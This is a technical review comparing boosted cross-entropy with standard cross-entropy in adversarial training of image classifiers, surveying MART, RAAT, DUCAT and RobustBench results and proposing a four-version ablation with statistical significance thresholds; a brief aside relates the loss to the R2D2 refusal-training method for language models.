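Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops the training attack soon after the network's prediction flips. Its code for MART uses these milder adversarial examples but keeps boosted cross-entropy. The examples lie just past the decision boundary, where the most likely wrong class is barely more likely than the true one, so the margin term is usually smaller than after a full attack.

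Tack and colleagues also kept BCE when they added their consistency term to MART. That term makes the network predict similar probabilities for adversarial examples built from two random crops or flips of the same image. They used CE when they added the term to standard adversarial training.

More recently, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds two terms to a main loss, which can be that of standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART. One term requires the network to have a lower loss when it damps certain internal activations than when it amplifies them. That term uses CE, so the method uses BCE only if the user picks MART as the main loss.

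Comparing plain MART with MART plus a new term tests the new term but not boosted cross-entropy (BCE), because both networks train on BCE.

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to treating BCE as a separate choice. Its method, DUCAT, gives the network a second "dummy" output for every class. An attacked photograph of a cat may be assigned to "cat" or "dummy cat", and the classifier reports "cat" either way. DUCAT uses CE by default, but the paper mentions BCE as a feasible alternative that would make DUCAT easier to combine with other methods.

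BCE would need adjusting for use with DUCAT. For a cat photograph, the most probable output other than "cat" may well be "dummy cat", which DUCAT treats as an acceptable answer. The margin term should therefore exclude both outputs and use the most probable of the remaining classes.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DUCAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 58.6% when added to standard adversarial training, but only from 46.7% to 50.2% when added to MART. On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 25.2% for the standard version and 27.4% for the MART version. These figures don't favour either loss consistently. They may also be too high, because the step that turns "dummy cat" back into "cat" lies outside the network whose gradients the attacker follows. An attack that ignores this step can end up pushing an image from "cat" to "dummy cat", which doesn't change the final label.

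### Robust Alignment with CE and with BCE

The clearest recent use of BCE is in *Robust Alignment*. Wang, Ye and colleagues name CE and BCE as two possible surrogates for the error count, and they train RAAT with CE and RAAT++ with BCE. RAAT++ also adds MART's weighted KL term, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of BCE. Both versions weaken the perturbation on boundary images and include a consistency term for correctly classified images.

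The next table shows their results, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The last three columns give the change in percentage points from RAAT to RAAT++.

| Dataset and network | RAAT, AutoAttack | RAAT++, AutoAttack | Change, AutoAttack | Change, PGD-10 | Change, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.94% | 47.50% | −0.4 | +0.3 | −4.0 |
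| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.65% | 25.32% | −0.3 | +1.6 | −5.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.88% | 17.21% | −0.7 | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 51.76% | 52.10% | +0.3 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 27.81% | 28.52% | +0.7 | +1.8 | −1.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 21.30% | 22.12% | +0.8 | +1.1 | −1.4 |

RAAT++ looks better under PGD-10 in every row. Under AutoAttack, it is worse on the small network and better on the large one. The changes on Tiny-ImageNet and on CIFAR-100 with the large network are much larger than the spread between runs, but the other three are less certain.

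The same paper's results for plain MART fit this pattern loosely. Under AutoAttack, MART and standard adversarial training are within about 0.1 points of each other on the ResNet-18 for all three datasets. On the WideResNet, MART leads by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-10. Perhaps only the larger network has enough capacity to meet BCE's extra demand, but this is a guess, because the comparison covers only two networks and the KL term changes at the same time as BCE.

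BCE is a likelier cause of the differences here than it would be in MART, because RAAT++ multiplies the weighted KL term by 1, whereas MART in the same experiments multiplies it by 6. If the KL term has little effect at this lower weight, BCE may account for much of the loss in natural accuracy, which is large on the ResNet-18. Wang, Ye and colleagues built on RAAT rather than RAAT++ for their comparison with the strongest existing methods.

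### What the leading networks use

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack where one is known. Among CIFAR-10 entries up to 2024, four of the top ten come from two papers, both of which use TRADES with β = 5.

| CIFAR-10 rank | Source | AutoAttack | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% and 71.59% | TRADES |
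| 5 and 10 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 70.69% and 67.31% | TRADES |
| 54 | The MART paper | 56.29% | BCE plus weighted KL term |

The first pair comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and the second from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Most of the other top-ten entries modify an existing robust network after training or combine it with a more accurate one. The fourth-ranked entry changes the architecture, and the ninth revises the KL divergence. None of the ten appears to use BCE.

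RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard is similar. Its top network, from Wang, Pang and colleagues, was also trained with TRADES at β = 5 and reaches 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard has no MART entry.

MART scores 56.29% on CIFAR-10 with a network trained with extra images, but several networks trained without extra images rank higher, including a WideResNet-34-10 at 58.04%.

The ranking is weak evidence against BCE, though, because the leaders had far more resources. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million generated images, while the MART network had 500,000 extra images. Nobody seems to have tried BCE at the larger scale. Adding it to these training recipes would also mean restructuring the objective, because BCE is a classification loss on the adversarial example and TRADES has no such loss.

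The leaderboard shows that other parts of training deserve attention before the choice of loss. Wang, Pang and colleagues used almost the same training procedure as an earlier group but generated the extra images with a better model. With a WideResNet-28-10 and one million generated images, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.0%, a larger gain than the changes of loss function reviewed so far have usually produced.

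Scale also has limits. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match human performance on CIFAR-10 under attack, even with unlimited data. They conclude that progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. A loss that added a percentage point of accuracy under attack with almost no extra compute would still be useful.

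### A similar term for language models

Adversarial training of language models has used a loss of the same form. R2D2, a method released with the HarmBench benchmark of harmful requests, trains a model on prompts that an attack keeps adapting to draw out a particular harmful reply. Its "away" loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of that reply, and its "toward" loss is −log q, where q is the probability of a refusal. Their sum has the form of BCE, with the refusal as the true class and the harmful reply as the strongest wrong class. Unlike BCE, R2D2 fixes the unwanted output in advance. The similarity is not evidence that one loss came from the other.

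### The four-version test

Someone deciding whether to use BCE for an image classifier can train four versions of the loss:

| | No KL term | Weighted KL term |
|---|---|---|
| CE | Standard adversarial training | MART with CE |
| BCE | BCE alone | MART |

Moving down a column changes only CE to BCE. The left column shows whether BCE helps by itself, which the MART paper left open.

Computing the average ratio of BCE to CE on adversarial training images with an existing network can quickly show whether the test is worth running. If the ratio is close to 1 for nearly all images, the margin term adds very little. If it is close to 2, as in any two-class problem, BCE is essentially doubled CE.

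The possible gain from any change of loss also matters. Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one each with standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and Tack and colleagues' method. For more than 80% of test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. The choice between these methods therefore changed the outcome for fewer than one image in five.

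The procedure for the full test is:

1. Use the same network, data, training schedule and attack for all four versions. The attack should maximise CE, as in MART.
2. Set aside part of the training data as a validation set.
3. Tune the weight decay separately for each version, trying the same values for all, for example 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0035.
4. Train each version with at least five random seeds at its best weight decay.
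5. Choose the checkpoint for each run by its robust accuracy on the validation set.
6. Measure natural accuracy, PGD-20 and AutoAttack on the test set, once, at the end.

With four weight decays and five seeds, this takes 36 training runs, 16 for tuning and 20 for the comparison. That is practical for a ResNet-18 but probably not for the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

The tuning matters because weight decay alone can produce a gain as large as the one attributed to the loss. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES, changing only the weight decay, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 53.1% to about 54%, enough to put the 2019 method back at the top of the AutoAttack benchmark in 2020. Researchers who tuned their new method but not the baseline could have mistaken such a gain for an effect of the loss.

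A few values of λ, the weight on the KL term, are also worth trying, because replacing CE with BCE at a fixed λ makes the KL term weaker relative to the classification loss. In the earlier worked example, the weighted KL term was 0.29, which is 32% of CE but 18% of BCE.

Step 5 needs a stronger attack than PGD-10, which both *Robust Alignment* and the DUCAT paper use to choose checkpoints. Bartoldson and colleagues evaluate many of their networks with 40 PGD steps on the logit gap. This attack suits checkpoint selection because its results tend to be only about one point above AutoAttack's and it takes far less compute.

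If BCE appears to help, a fifth version is worth adding as a control for step size. It multiplies CE by the average ratio of BCE to CE during training.

### How large a difference counts?

Robust accuracy varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained one network five times and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points under AutoAttack. In *Robust Alignment*, it is often 0.2 to 0.4 for the baseline methods. If s is the standard deviation between runs and each version has n seeds, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

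$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For s = 0.3 and five seeds, the standard error is 0.19 points, so a difference below about 0.4 could easily be chance. Claiming that BCE helps more with the KL term than without it requires comparing two differences, which raises the standard error to 0.27 and the threshold to about 0.5.

The test set adds uncertainty that more seeds do not remove. If exactly one of two networks is correct on 10% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, their measured difference in accuracy estimates the difference on new images with a standard error of about 0.3 points. A gain of half a point on one dataset is therefore weak grounds for changing a training procedure, and testing on a second dataset would help more than training with a sixth seed.

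### What the results would mean

| Result under AutoAttack | Interpretation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| BCE beats CE in both columns | BCE helps, whatever the KL term does | Use BCE |
| BCE beats CE only with the KL term | The gain depends on the combination | Use BCE only within MART |
| BCE beats CE only without the KL term | The two additions do overlapping work | Use whichever is more robust |
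| BCE and CE are level | No useful effect in this setting | Keep CE |
| BCE is worse | The extra penalty does harm here | Keep CE |

If BCE alone is level with full MART, it has a small practical advantage, because training is slightly cheaper without the KL term.

A gain under AutoAttack may come with lower natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, RAAT++ gained 0.3 points of robust accuracy over RAAT but lost 4.7 points of natural accuracy, which few users would accept. On Tiny-ImageNet, it gained 0.8 points and lost 1.4, a trade-off some users might accept. To compare the losses fairly, one can raise λ in the CE version until its natural accuracy matches that of the BCE version, then compare robust accuracy. If robust accuracy is also equal, BCE achieves only the same trade-off as raising λ.

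If BCE improves accuracy under PGD-20 but not under AutoAttack, it has made the network harder for one weak attack to fool without making it more robust. RAAT++ shows this on the ResNet-18, where accuracy rose by up to 1.6 points under PGD-10 and fell by up to 0.7 under AutoAttack.

Computing the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack for each of the four versions could determine which part of MART makes PGD overestimate robustness. A gap that widens from CE to BCE in both columns suggests that BCE is the cause, while one that widens only from left to right suggests the KL term. In *Robust Alignment*, the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is 0.2 to 1.9 points wider for RAAT++ than for RAAT in all six settings. BCE is a plausible cause because the KL term there is weak, but confirming this requires testing the version with BCE and no KL term.
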